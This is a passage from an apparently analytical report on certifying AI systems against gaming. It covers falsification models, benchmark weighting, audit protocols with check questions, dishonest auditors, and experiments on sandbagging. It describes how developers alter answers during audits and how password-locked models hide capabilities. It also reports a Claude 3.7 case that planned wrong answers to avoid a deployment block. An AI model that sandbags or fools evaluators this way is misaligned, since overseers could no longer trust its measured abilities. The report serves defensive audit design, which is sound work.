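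Suppose *c* is 0.5 and the test passes half of the safe-looking systems and no others. Of the 70 unsafe systems, developers could repair 20 at a cost of 0.4 each and the other 50 at 0.8 each. They repair the 20, which raises the user's payoff from 0.15 to 0.25. No test would lead them to repair the other 50, even though repairing each one would cost less than approval is worth.

Repair can also change which test is best. Suppose developers could repair all 70 systems at 0.4 each. If they did so under the same test, every system that failed would be safe. The user would realise this and approve those systems too, so developers would have no reason to repair.

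The certifier does better if it passes every safe-looking system and half of the unsafe-looking ones. The reward for repair is still 0.5, so developers repair all 70 systems. All 100 then pass, and the user gets 1 per system. She has no reason to approve a system that fails, because only unsafe systems can fail.

If developers could not repair their systems, this test would be useless. It would pass 30 safe systems and 35 unsafe ones, so accepting a system that passed would have negative expected value, and the user would reject every system. The test can also fail when repair is possible. If the user expects no repairs, they will reject every system, and developers will then have no reason to repair any.

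### How detection raises the limit

If the user can detect falsification and her prior stays at 30% whatever repairs a developer makes, the best test approves every safe system and approves an unsafe one with probability 0.102(1 − *c*). A repair is therefore worth 1 − 0.102(1 − *c*).

| Cost of falsification | Most a developer would pay for a repair, hidden falsification | Most it would pay, detected falsification |
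|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

When falsification is hidden, the certifier can deter it only by giving safe and unsafe systems similar chances of approval, which also makes repair less attractive. Detection lets the certifier widen the gap, because devaluation now provides most of the deterrence. The simpler three-grade test achieves almost as much. With free falsification, it approves one unsafe system in seven, so a repair is worth 0.86. If the user can commit to rejecting everything once she detects falsification, the accurate test makes a repair worth 1.

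Repair also fixes a weakness of the best test, which left the developer indifferent between honesty and cheating. When falsification is free, an honest developer gains 0.90 from each repaired system. A developer that falsifies 3/7 of its remaining unsafe systems gains only 0.35, because the user then accepts only the top grade, which the unrepaired system might have got through falsification anyway. So a developer that has repaired even one system strictly prefers to be honest.

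These figures depend on the fixed prior. If users learned that most developers had repaired their systems, they would trust each grade more and tolerate more falsification before rejecting one. The certifier would then have to redesign the test.

### Models in which the tested party can improve

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) studies people who face an automated classifier and can manipulate their features, improve them or do nothing. Some choose manipulation because it takes less effort, even though it might fail and improving would guarantee that they pass. The paper suggests a parallel with students, since those who cheat typically have higher grades. AI developers may likewise be most tempted to cheat when their system is nearly good enough.

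When a developer can only falsify test results, the certifier gains by setting the bar above what the user needs. If the developer can only improve the system itself, a higher bar may backfire. Suppose each point of real safety costs the developer 0.8. A developer with a system at −1 will improve it to reach a bar at 0, which costs 0.8, but not to reach a bar at 1, which costs 1.6. The user then loses a system that would have become good enough for her.

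*Multi-dimensional Test Design* finds the same contrast with two criteria, and adds a result about the order of the tests. The examiner wants to approve as many qualified candidates as possible without approving any unqualified ones. If candidates manipulate, the examiner does best by giving strict tests one after the other in a fixed order. If they really improve, the examiner does best by setting the tests at the true standards and giving both at once, though under mild conditions giving them in a random order may work just as well.

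Suppose the hospital chatbot must avoid recommending dangerous doses and must also answer ordinary questions. If the tests come one after the other, a company that manipulates them can present a very cautious version first and a more talkative one second. This makes passing easier for good and bad companies alike. The strict tests are meant to keep the bad ones out, while the easier procedure lets back in some good ones that the strict tests would have excluded.

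When a company passes by actually improving its chatbot, giving both tests at once forces it to build one chatbot that meets both standards. If the tests were given separately, it could meet the standards one at a time. The paper's example is a bank that buys liquid assets before a liquidity test and sheds them before a leverage test.

Most auditors would probably freeze one version of the model and run every test on it, whatever they suspected. That seems sensible if they can't set the passing thresholds precisely, because separate tests protect the user only when the thresholds are strict enough to fail every unqualified system.

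The case for randomness also weakens when developers can invest in quality. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2026) studies a certifier that wants to raise average quality. Each producer privately knows its own ability, chooses a quality level and earns what the market thinks its product is worth. The test measures real quality, so producers cannot falsify the result.

In a simple case of Xiao's model, certifying only products that meet a quality threshold leads to higher average quality than publishing each product's exact quality. Let quality *q* cost a producer *q*²/2 divided by its ability, and let abilities be spread evenly from 1 to 2. If the certifier publishes exact quality, each producer chooses a quality equal to its ability, so the average is 1.5. If the certifier instead passes only products with a quality of at least 2, every producer chooses 2, although the least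 able one only breaks even, and the average rises to 2.

Xiao proves that, for many common distributions of ability, the certifier can't do better than setting a minimum standard and publishing exact scores for products that meet it. If high ability is at least as common as low ability across the whole range, a pass/fail test does equally well. Randomness helps when low ability is most common and middling ability is scarce compared with the two extremes. The certifier might then give a seal to every product that meets the standard and publish full assessments for only some of them. Weaker producers invest partly to get the same seal as better ones, and stronger producers invest partly to avoid being mistaken for worse ones.

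In a related setting, Augias and Perez-Richet's *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (2023) finds that random selection encourages investment, especially among the best candidates, but that a deterministic pass/fail rule is still optimal. Under hidden falsification, by contrast, the certifier often had to reject safe systems at random. So a certifier needs to know whether developers will mostly fake results or mostly improve their systems before it can tell whether random selection makes sense.

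### When developers differ in their ability to game

The models so far assume that everyone knows what falsification costs. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, instead study people who differ in how well they can game a measure and whose ability is known only to themselves. Suppose one company's chatbot deserves a safety score of 80 and gaming adds 10, while another's deserves 60 and gaming adds 30. Both score 90, so the user can't tell which is safer. If gaming added 20 to every score, the user could subtract 20 to get the score each chatbot deserves.

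Perez-Richet and Skreta point out that, under Frankel and Kartik's assumptions, gaming doesn't distort information when everyone's gaming ability is known, because better types still score higher. In their own model, falsification does damage even though its cost is known, because developers only need to reach a threshold, so safe and unsafe systems can get the same grade.

Frankel and Kartik conclude that decision-makers should commit to relying on manipulable data less than seems justified. An example constructed for this report shows why. Developers game more when the user puts more weight on the score, so let the score equal true safety plus *w* times gaming ability, where *w* is that weight. Safety and gaming ability vary independently, each with a variance of 1.

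A user who can't commit to a weight in advance ends up putting a weight of 0.68 on the scores, with an average squared error of 0.32. If she commits to a weight of 0.59, developers game less and the error falls to 0.29. But less gaming makes the scores more reliable, so once they are in, she will want to raise the weight to 0.74.

In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025), an intermediary sees several features of a candidate and publishes a single score for a user. The most accurate score gives some features too little weight, to discourage distortion, and others too much, to keep the score right on average. The user does better with this score than with the full data, because she would reweight the features herself if she could see them. For a certifier that measures many aspects of a chatbot, this is an argument against publishing every sub-score.

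*Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* warns that making a measure harder to game can increase gaming when scores set prices, such as wages or credit terms, and gaming accounts for most of the variation in scores. The market's trust in the measure then grows faster than the opportunities for gaming shrink. This increase in gaming never happens when scores only determine who gets a fixed number of places. An insurer that ties its premiums to a chatbot's safety score should therefore be more cautious about a partial fix than a hospital that buys the three best chatbots.

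*Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) extends the theory of falsification to agents who differ in ways the designer can't observe. How hard an agent finds it to falsify a score depends on the true score and on a trait only the agent knows, such as gaming ability or discomfort with lying. The designer could ask agents about this trait and apply different rules to different answers, but agents can lie about it without penalty. The preliminary draft finds that in several leading cases the designer doesn't need to ask, because the best approval rule depends only on the submitted score.

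When the certifier doesn't know each developer's cost of falsifying, the user can be better off if some falsification is allowed. In a variation on the running example, again the author's own, falsification is hidden and costs 0.2 for a fifth of developers and 0.8 for the rest, and the certifier can't tell them apart. To stop all falsification, it can pass only 20% of safe-looking systems, which gives the user 0.06. If it passes 80%, the low-cost fifth falsify their 14 unsafe systems. On average, 24 safe systems and about 11 unsafe ones then pass, and the user gets 0.128.

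The limit on repair now differs between developers. Under the second test, making a system safe is worth 0.8 to a developer that is bad at falsifying but only 0.2 to one that is good at it, so the developers best at gaming an audit have the least reason to fix their systems.

### Which test items should count most

A benchmark usually gives every question the same weight. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) ask in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* what the weights should be if AI companies train their models in response. In their setup, a designer publishes the weights, and a company then decides how much to spend on different kinds of training. The company dislikes risk, so it invests less in questions where its results depend heavily on luck.

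For a single question, the best weight is

*v* = *xw* / (*x* + *rs*),

where *w* is the social value of doing better on it, *x* is how easily training improves performance, *s* is the noise in the results and *r* is the company's aversion to risk. If *w* and *x* are both 1 and *rs* is 0.25, the weight is 0.8. With four times as much noise it falls to 0.5. With many questions, the formula also takes into account that one kind of training can improve several of them at once.

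Haupt and colleagues estimated stand-ins for these quantities on OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks. For social value, they used a survey in which 1,500 workers said which tasks they wanted AI to take over and where they wanted to stay involved, and they used a language model to match the test questions to types of work. For ease of improvement, they compared 4-billion-parameter models that had received different amounts of training. For noise, they used eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random starting point.

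They report four findings:

- Only 6% of the matches, weighted by how workers felt about automation, fell on work where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. Between 27 and 29% fell on work where they wanted little or no AI.
- For each of the 52 maths questions in the comparison, some general-knowledge question did at least as well on both measures of workers' wishes and better on one.
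- Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve half of the questions, reinforcement learning was cheapest for 35%, and more pretraining was cheapest for 14%.
- Results were noisiest on benchmarks with deliberately tempting wrong answers. After adjustment for difficulty, HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the right ending for a passage, was about three times as noisy as the exam questions in MMLU.

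These findings come from models far smaller than today's leading ones, and workers' wishes don't include those of patients and many other people. Haupt and colleagues also don't calculate a final set of weights.

For audits, the larger problem is that the model counts every gain on a question as a real gain. Among the easiest tenth of questions, about $385 of fine-tuning was enough for a 10% improvement. If that improvement reflects a real skill, the formula is right to give such questions more weight, because the company will respond by building the skill. If the company is only learning the questions, they should get less weight, because they are the cheapest to fake. A certifier can't tell which is happening from the price alone, and would first have to check whether the gain carries over to new questions, worded as patients would word them.

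### Publishing or withholding the questions

The obvious defence against narrow training is to keep the test questions secret. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated how this might affect a market over 40 monthly rounds in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. Six AI companies compete for 51 groups of customers, watched by investors, a regulator and the media. Each company's model has a level of ability in each of six areas, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. Companies decide what to improve using benchmark scores, market shares and some signs of what customers need. They can't see exactly how much weight each benchmark gives each area, or how satisfied customers are. In one version, language models make the decisions for companies, investors and the regulator. In another, fixed rules do.

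Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's benchmark score and how well the model serves the customers whose needs best match that benchmark. In the version of their study run by language models, replacing published benchmarks with withheld ones shrank the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks. The gap widened in all ten repetitions on the other three, which tested instruction following, legal reasoning and clinical reasoning. In the version that used fixed rules, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks.

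The clinical reasoning benchmark shows how secrecy can backfire. In the simulation, it mainly measures medical knowledge. Dave and colleagues assume that a withheld version never weighs the six areas exactly as the published one does, and here the withheld version gives less credit for knowledge and more for general reasoning. The companies' models have become better at reasoning than at knowledge because the other benchmarks reward reasoning. Their clinical scores therefore rise, although they serve clinical customers no better.

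When the withheld questions kept the same weights as the published ones, no benchmark widened consistently. So the harm comes from the mismatch between the two sets of weights, not from secrecy. The result also depends on the mix of benchmarks. With fixed rules, the two domain benchmarks never widened if the market started with a test of specialist knowledge, but instruction following widened every time.

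The simulation provides little evidence about whether secrecy deters gaming. In the version with fixed rules, 93 to 96% of the change came from scoring the same models with different weights, and 11 of the 13 benchmarks had no clear effect on what companies built. Dave and colleagues also didn't tell the simulated companies to aim at the withheld tests, and they offer the results as hypotheses about real markets, not predictions. Secret questions may still be the best protection against a company that memorises answers.

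A certifier that withholds questions should therefore check that they measure the same thing as the published ones. It could run both sets on several models whose developers had seen neither, and look for models that do better or worse on one set than on the other. It would have to repeat the check as models develop. In the simulation, the companies' starting abilities pointed in the wrong direction on three benchmarks, because the mismatch mattered only after their models' abilities had become uneven.

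## Experiments on providers that alter their answers during an audit

The theory depends on the cost of falsification and the chance of detecting it, and the examples so far have assumed values for both. Computer scientists have started to estimate them for one kind of falsification, in which a developer gives the certifier different answers than it gives customers. Most of this work concerns fairness audits of models that answer yes or no, where the answers a developer would have to alter are easy to count.

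That count doesn't directly measure what a provider stands to lose by altering its answers. Changing an answer takes very little computation, so the loss is almost entirely the expected penalty, and the detection rate matters most.

### How few answers it takes

In an audit by queries, the certifier sends a model a set of inputs, such as 400 loan applications, and records the decisions without seeing the model itself. A common measure of fairness is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. If a bank's model approves 120 of 200 men and 108 of 200 women, the gap is 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06. The model passes if the gap is within a tolerance, such as 0.05.

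Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, work out how many answers a developer must alter to pass. One altered answer moves a group's rate by 1 divided by the size of the group, so the developer needs at least

(gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group,

rounded up. In a balanced audit of 400 queries, two altered answers can hide a gap of 0.01. The bank only has to tell the certifier that it would approve two more of the women, and its real customers get the same decisions as before. Unbalanced audits are even easier to fool. If one group supplies only 40 of the 400 queries, a single altered answer moves the gap by 0.025.

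The two-answer figure is a little less alarming than it sounds, because with 200 people in each group, chance alone typically moves the measured gap by about 0.05. An audit of this size can't reliably tell 0.06 from 0.05 even when the provider alters nothing. But a provider can hide a gap of 0.10, which such an audit would usually notice, by altering only 20 answers, or one in twenty.

### Check questions

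To catch altered answers, the certifier can include check questions, for which it already knows how the model answers ordinary customers. It might have asked them earlier through the developer's public service. A single changed answer to a check question exposes the developer.

Let *n* be the number of queries, *m* the number of altered answers and *k* the number of check questions, and let *q* be the chance that the developer fails to recognise a check question as one. The probability of detection is then

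1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*.

Suppose the developer alters 2 of 400 answers and recognises one check question in five, so *q* is 0.8. Each check question then has a 0.4% chance of exposing the developer. An auditor would catch the developer 2% of the time with five check questions and 18% of the time with fifty.

Suppose we apply these rates to the running example with hidden falsification, and a developer that the certifier catches loses five times what approval is worth, including the approval itself. With five check questions, the expected loss from falsification is about 0.1, and the best test gives the user 0.03 per system. With fifty, the expected loss rises to 0.91 and her payoff to 0.27, close to the 0.30 she would get from honest developers. Collecting 45 more reference answers seems an easy way to get most of the benefit of honesty, provided that developers really face the penalty and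 the certifier passes more safe-looking systems as the expected loss rises.

### Hiding which answers count

A developer that can see all the queries knows exactly when it has altered enough answers. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that takes this knowledge away:

1. The certifier and the developer agree on a large pool of questions, say 2,000.
2. The developer answers all of them and sends the certifier a cryptographic digest, which fixes the answers without revealing them.
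3. The certifier picks 400 questions at random and fetches only those answers. It uses private information retrieval, a technique for reading an entry in a database without letting the owner learn which entry it was.
4. The certifier computes the gap from the 400 answers.

The certifier sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which matters to a developer that wants to protect a trade secret.

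Altering two answers now achieves very little, because on average fewer than one of them ends up in the sample. The bank has to alter 10 answers to bring the gap in the whole pool down to the tolerance. Even then, the gap in a random sample will exceed the tolerance about half the time, so a developer that wants to pass reliably has to alter more than 10. Each extra alteration raises the chance that a check question exposes the changes.

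Godinot and colleagues estimated the effect for models they had trained on three public datasets: credit card defaults, reoffending by criminal defendants (COMPAS) and posts from one day on Twitter. They assumed the developer wants to hide half of its model's gap and that *q* is 0.8. The table shows how often 50 check questions would catch the developer.

| Data and groups compared | True gap | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden sample |
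|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter posts, language | 0.008 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

These rates come from putting the number of altered answers into the detection formula, so their accuracy depends on the assumed *q*. If the developer recognised four in five check questions instead of one in five, the 90% in the top row would fall to 43%.

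The improvement from hiding the sample also depends on how cautious the developer is. In all seven comparisons that Godinot and colleagues report, the developer alters enough answers to erase the gap completely when the sample is hidden, but only enough to erase half of it in the ordinary audit. This difference alone roughly doubles the share of altered answers. They chose complete erasure because their theorem requires a safety margin too large for the developer to reach. However, the theorem gives a number of alterations that is sufficient for passing, so fewer may be enough.

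For COMPAS and race, a rough calculation using the normal approximation suggests that the developer would need to alter about 94 answers, not 156, to have an 80% chance of passing. Fifty check questions would then catch the developer about 75% of the time. That is still better than the ordinary audit's 68%, but most of the protection comes from the check questions.

The protocol itself runs quickly and exchanges little data. Fetching an answer took about 1 millisecond from a 128 KiB database, which can hold a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8 GiB one. The data exchanged ranged from about 8 KiB to 2.4 MiB. These figures exclude the preparation before the first query and the developer's work in answering the larger pool.

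### Comparing the answers with the truth

Sometimes the certifier can't find out how the model answers ordinary customers, but knows the right answers. For instance, it may have past loan applications and know who repaid. A developer that alters the model's answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong, so an unusually high error rate is a sign of manipulation.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that this check fails if the developer knows what the certifier will compare the answers with. The certifier must consider some fair sets of answers plausible, since otherwise it could condemn the developer without an audit. A developer that knows which answers look plausible can therefore send a set that is both plausible and fair. A public benchmark doesn't protect against this, so the certifier has to keep its reference data private.

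Privacy isn't enough if the reference data show no gap between the groups. Many accurate models are then close to fair already, and a developer can move from a slightly unfair set of answers to a fair one without adding noticeable errors. In the theoretical model, the detection rate is 0 in this case. It reaches 1 when the certifier's error threshold is so strict that a fair set of answers can only just meet it. (The printed formula for the cases in between has a sign error, because it adds a volume that the proof subtracts.)

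Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used two datasets to test how much unfairness a developer could hide in practice. In one, models used 2018 census data for Minnesota to predict whether a person had a job, and the groups compared for fairness differed by race. In the other, an image model predicted attributes of celebrities from their photos, such as whether they were smiling, and the groups differed by gender. The simulated developer applied standard methods for repairing an unfair model only to its answers to the certifier.

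These methods could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups, and in almost all cases they hid the model's unfairness completely. The alterations are hard for a certifier to detect because honest models also make mistakes, with error rates of about 10 to 20%. Altering one answer in twenty is enough to hide a 10-point gap in a balanced audit, and it raises the error rate by at most 5 points.

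Sending more queries eliminated hidden unfairness only when the task was easy. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues based the error threshold on the most accurate model they could train and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries. When the task was recognising a smile, the amount of unfairness that a developer could hide without exceeding the threshold fell to zero. Honest models recognise smiles about equally well, so the certifier can set a strict threshold. In the other three cases shown, a developer could still hide some unfairness however many queries the certifier sent.

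A check question is better at distinguishing altered answers from ordinary errors because it compares the model's answer with the one it gave the day before. A model whose answers haven't been altered may well be wrong, but its answer is unlikely to change overnight.

### When an auditor helps the developer

All these safeguards assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies audits run by several organisations, such as hospitals or employers, when one or more of them secretly work for the developer. Each organisation queries a model with its own confidential cases and shares only the totals: how many people from each group it asked about, and how many got a positive answer. Those working for the developer invent their totals.

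Biswas and colleagues used two language models as classifiers, Qwen2.5-7B to detect toxic online comments and Llama-3.1-8B to predict people's occupations from short biographies. Among healthcare biographies, for example, Llama labelled 30% of the women as nurses but only 3% of the men. Twenty honest auditors and up to 19 dishonest ones each sent 300 queries per round, for up to 150 rounds. A model counted as fair if the estimated gap was at most 0.05.

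On the biographies, a single dishonest auditor among 21 made the model look fair in 5% of runs when the true gap was 0.27, in 40% when it was 0.15, and in all runs when it was 0.06. Two dishonest auditors made the model look fair in every run.

The defence compares each auditor's new totals with that auditor's earlier ones. Honest auditors draw their cases from the same files each time, so their rates stay fairly steady, while a dishonest auditor keeps adjusting its numbers to cancel out the others'. If an auditor's new totals differ from its past by *S* standard deviations, with *S* capped at 8, the other auditors multiply those totals by 1/(1 + *S*)². Suppose an auditor has reported a positive rate of one half and then claims 150 positive answers out of 150. That is about 12 standard deviations from the expected 75, so the cap applies and the new totals are multiplied by 1/81.

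| Method of combining the totals | Unfair model passes as fair | Average error in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 97% | 0.158 |
| Median | 24% | 0.135 |
| Average without the extremes | 41% | 0.090 |
| Comparison with each auditor's past | 3% | 0.034 |

These results are for the biographies, averaged over all numbers of dishonest auditors. The median and the trimmed average do badly because they discount unusual results, and an honest hospital with unusual patients produces results much like a dishonest auditor's. The hardest model to judge was the one with a gap of 0.06, since a tiny error would make it pass. With 19 of the 39 auditors dishonest, it still passed in 20% of runs.

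The dishonest auditors in these experiments didn't coordinate, and they all adjusted their answers constantly, which is the strategy the defence is designed to detect. Biswas and colleagues argue that an auditor who lied consistently would be less able to cancel the honest results, but they didn't test one. They also assume that the developer can't tell audit queries from ordinary traffic, and therefore that the model's answers are always genuine.

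Fifty well-disguised check questions may make altered answers expensive, but they don't raise the cost of falsification beyond the price of one corrupt auditor.

### Scoring every version at its worst

A certifier can also change the scoring so that a particular manipulation no longer helps a provider. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* develops this approach for platforms that recommend content. Suppose a classifier scores each post for harm from 0 to 1, and a platform passes if the average score of the posts it recommends is at most 0.20. The same harmful post may exist in several versions, with different captions or wording, and some versions get low scores. A platform can then pass by recommending the low-scoring versions, even though users see just as much harmful material.

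In the paper's example, one harmful post scores 0.85 in its original version and 0.10 in another. If every harmful version scores at least 0.10, an average of 0.20 means that the harmful share of recommendations is at most 0.20/0.10 = 2.0, or 200%, which guarantees nothing because a share can't exceed 100%.

The remedy is to group equivalent versions into classes and give each version the highest score in its class. In the example, every harmful recommendation then adds at least 0.85 to the total, and the bound becomes

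0.20 / 0.85 = 0.235.

So a platform that passes can devote at most 23.5% of its recommendations to harmful content, whatever versions it chooses. Switching versions no longer changes the score, which makes the test what the theory calls falsification-proof against this manipulation, even if switching takes no money or effort, and the certifier doesn't have to reject any platform at random.

A simulated platform that maximized profit recommended only harmful posts under the original scoring and still passed. When each version was scored at its class maximum, the harmful share fell to 7.4% and the platform's assumed profit fell by 18%. Scoring each version at its class average also stops the switching, but it gives a weaker bound of 0.421, and the harmful share was 14.6%. Over 500 randomly generated catalogues, the harmful share averaged 100% under the original scoring and 11.6% under class-maximum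 scoring.

The bound needs two things from the certifier:

- The classifier must recognise at least one version of every harmful post. If all versions of one post score 0.05 or less, the bound rises to 4 and is useless again.
- The labels must be right for each item, not just on average. If annotators mistake one harmful post for a harmless one, the platform could recommend nothing else.

The test uses invented scores and profits, and it covers only one kind of manipulation, choosing among versions that the certifier has already listed. It doesn't cover newly written versions, attacks on the classifier or lobbying over which versions count as equivalent. Each harmless post in the simulated catalogues has only one version, so the results don't show how often one alarming caption would give a harmless post a bad score.

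### What carries over to safety tests

Class-maximum scoring seems easy to adapt to chatbots. The certifier would word each dangerous request in several ways and score the chatbot by its worst answer to each request. Suppose it tests 20 requests in 10 wordings each, and for half of the requests exactly one wording gets a dangerous answer. The average failure rate is 5%, but a determined user could get help with 50% of the requests. Training the chatbot on a few of the wordings would improve the average but not the class-maximum score.

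The worst answer is also the one most likely to reflect a mistake by the judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, about 10% of requests that receive only safe answers will fail on at least one of ten wordings. A certifier using this method should have people confirm the failures.

Comparison with the truth carries over badly. In lending, a developer that alters its answers makes some of them wrong, but refusing to explain bomb-making is the right answer, and every developer knows it. A falsified refusal therefore looks both safe and correct. The certifier might still notice that the system is too cautious if it mixes in harmless questions, because a version that refuses everything doubtful will also refuse some of those. (When developers hide a dangerous capability, which is a form of sandbagging, the falsified answers are the worse ones.)

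Hiding the sample doesn't help much against a filter that sends every question in the pool to a more cautious model. The developer doesn't need to know which 400 answers count if altering all 2,000 has no downside. The protocol also shows the developer the whole pool, so the certifier would need new questions for the next audit. A larger pool is affordable for short questions, but much less so for tests in which an AI agent works on each task for hours.

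Check questions are the most promising of these methods for safety tests, and they may work better there than in fairness audits. In the hospital example, the chatbot gives dangerous answers to about 10 of the certifier's 1,000 questions when patients ask them. The developer can pass with at most one dangerous answer, so it has to alter nine. With 50 randomly chosen check questions, the certifier would catch the developer only 30% of the time if *q* is 0.8. But the certifier can first ask its questions while posing as an ordinary patient, then use the ones that got dangerous answers as checks. The developer must alter its answers to nine in ten of those, so the certifier would catch it 72% of the time with one such question and 92% with two.

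This calculation assumes that the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question, which most chatbots don't. A single different answer therefore proves little, and the certifier has to compare totals. Suppose it sends all 1,000 questions through both routes and gets 10 dangerous answers as a patient but only 1 as the certifier. If the same chatbot were behind both routes, a split at least that favourable to the certifier's route would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time. The certifier should send both sets of questions in the same period, because a legitimate update in between could also explain the difference.

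None of this works before a model's release, because there are no ordinary customers to imitate yet. The certifier can instead keep the answers from the audit and repeat the questions once the public has access. Worse answers are grounds for a penalty, and the prospect of one discourages falsification during the audit. But any falsification is still hidden from the user when she decides whether to approve the system.

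## Experiments on models prepared to hide what they can do

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model could help with something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network, and a model passes by scoring low. AI companies use these tests to decide how many safeguards a new model needs. Since a low score makes release quicker and cheaper, a developer may want its model to score below its true ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

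Wrong answers can expose a cheating provider in a fairness audit, but a safe model would also give wrong answers on a test for dangerous abilities. Although a high score on such a test proves that a model has the ability, a model can score low either because it lacks the ability or because it didn't use it.

The theory so far concerns sandbagging by a developer, who prepares a model to underperform, but a model might also sandbag of its own accord. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* reproduces a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 took a biology test on which, according to its documentation, a high score would prevent deployment. The model planned in its written reasoning to give some wrong answers, but it then dropped the plan and submitted correct ones. Fining the developer would do little to prevent this kind of sandbagging, because the model deceives the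 developer too.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to look for the second kind. The tester gives a model ordinary data-analysis questions and tells it that some of its abilities will be removed if it scores well. But to measure underperformance, the tester still needs to know the model's true ability, which may be unknown.

### The auditing game

In December 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which reports a contest between people who prepared models and people who examined them. The preparers could train the models directly to underperform, which the researchers consider representative of a malicious developer. The experiment therefore comes close to the theory's setting.

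A red team of three or four people prepared five language models, two that sandbagged and three that were honest. The red team also gave some models harmless but odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the examiners. A secret password restored the sandbagging models' performance, which let the organisers confirm which models were sandbagging. A model counted as sandbagging only if the password raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test.

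A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, coding, graduate-level science, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. The blue team had the models' weights and could compare each model with a small one known to be honest. It spent up to 160 person-hours without training the models, then up to 80 more with training allowed. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbagging models and at 50% or less for every honest model.

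| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, no training | Blue team's estimate, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model in five correctly at first, and two in five once it could train them. Guessing at random would have done slightly better on average. In its first report, the team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team's estimates are probably more extreme than what it believed, because the rules rewarded confidence.

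The result depended on how hard the red team tried. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team identified one of the two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other, and flagged none of the three that were not sandbagging.

### Why honest models looked guilty

The blue team relied most on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, and nobody found them suspicious. Yew really was weak, but the team expected more from a model of its apparent size and read its ordinary failures as deliberate.

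Prompting also gave the team misleading results. The team tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a sudden improvement to reveal a hidden ability. But honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did, and Yew improved more than Cedar. An 8-point gain on the hacking test led the team to correctly suspect Oak, but many other gains were false alarms.

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, in this case for signs of deception, did better. Cedar's probe scores were clearly higher than the honest reference model's on many tests. But the probes also reacted to harmless double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the results.

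After the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues tried further methods. Adding random noise to a sandbagging model's weights can improve its score, because the noise may disrupt whatever holds its performance back. The best score under noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where a model sandbagged and 1.04 times on tasks where it didn't. The difference is real, but too small and inconsistent to establish that a particular model is sandbagging.

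### One correct demonstration

Training worked much better. The blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task from the test, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly and measured the improvement. This always raised Cedar's performance above the level that the password restored. It would also have exposed Oak, whose score on the hacking test rose by about 35 points in the later analysis, but the team ran out of time to try this. The team had trained Oak only on other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking and wrongly became less suspicious.

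Some honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the team kept accusing it. The honest reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration.

Oak's 35-point improvement also overstated its sandbagging. The password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than removing the lock. An auditor who sees an improvement can't tell how much of it the developer was hiding.

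Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An auditor can train every model on a correct demonstration and grade the trained version, without accusing anyone of sandbagging. Baobab's 10-point gain is then no longer a false alarm, because it measures what the model could do for anyone able to train it. A developer that doesn't let customers train the model could reasonably object to a grade based on that gain.

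This only works if the auditor is allowed to train the model and can produce a good demonstration. For open-ended research, there may be no agreed correct answer to demonstrate. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that reasons about when to sandbag, because such a model might behave well in training and still underperform elsewhere.

### What these errors would do to the theory's rules

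The calculations in this part are the author's inference. Five models, some designed to look suspicious, are far too few to estimate error rates, so the numbers only illustrate how errors matter.

In the running example with a falsification cost of 0.5, suppose the certifier uses an accurate test and rejects every model that the blue team flags. The team flagged one of the two sandbaggers in each phase. At that rate, a developer that falsified would win approval half the time, for an expected value of 0.5, which just equals the cost. The rule would therefore deter falsification, but the certifier would also reject the safe systems that the team wrongly flagged.

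| Detector | Sandbaggers flagged | Honest models flagged | User's payoff per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, best test for hidden falsification | – | – | 0.15 |
| Blue team without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Blue team with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.10 |
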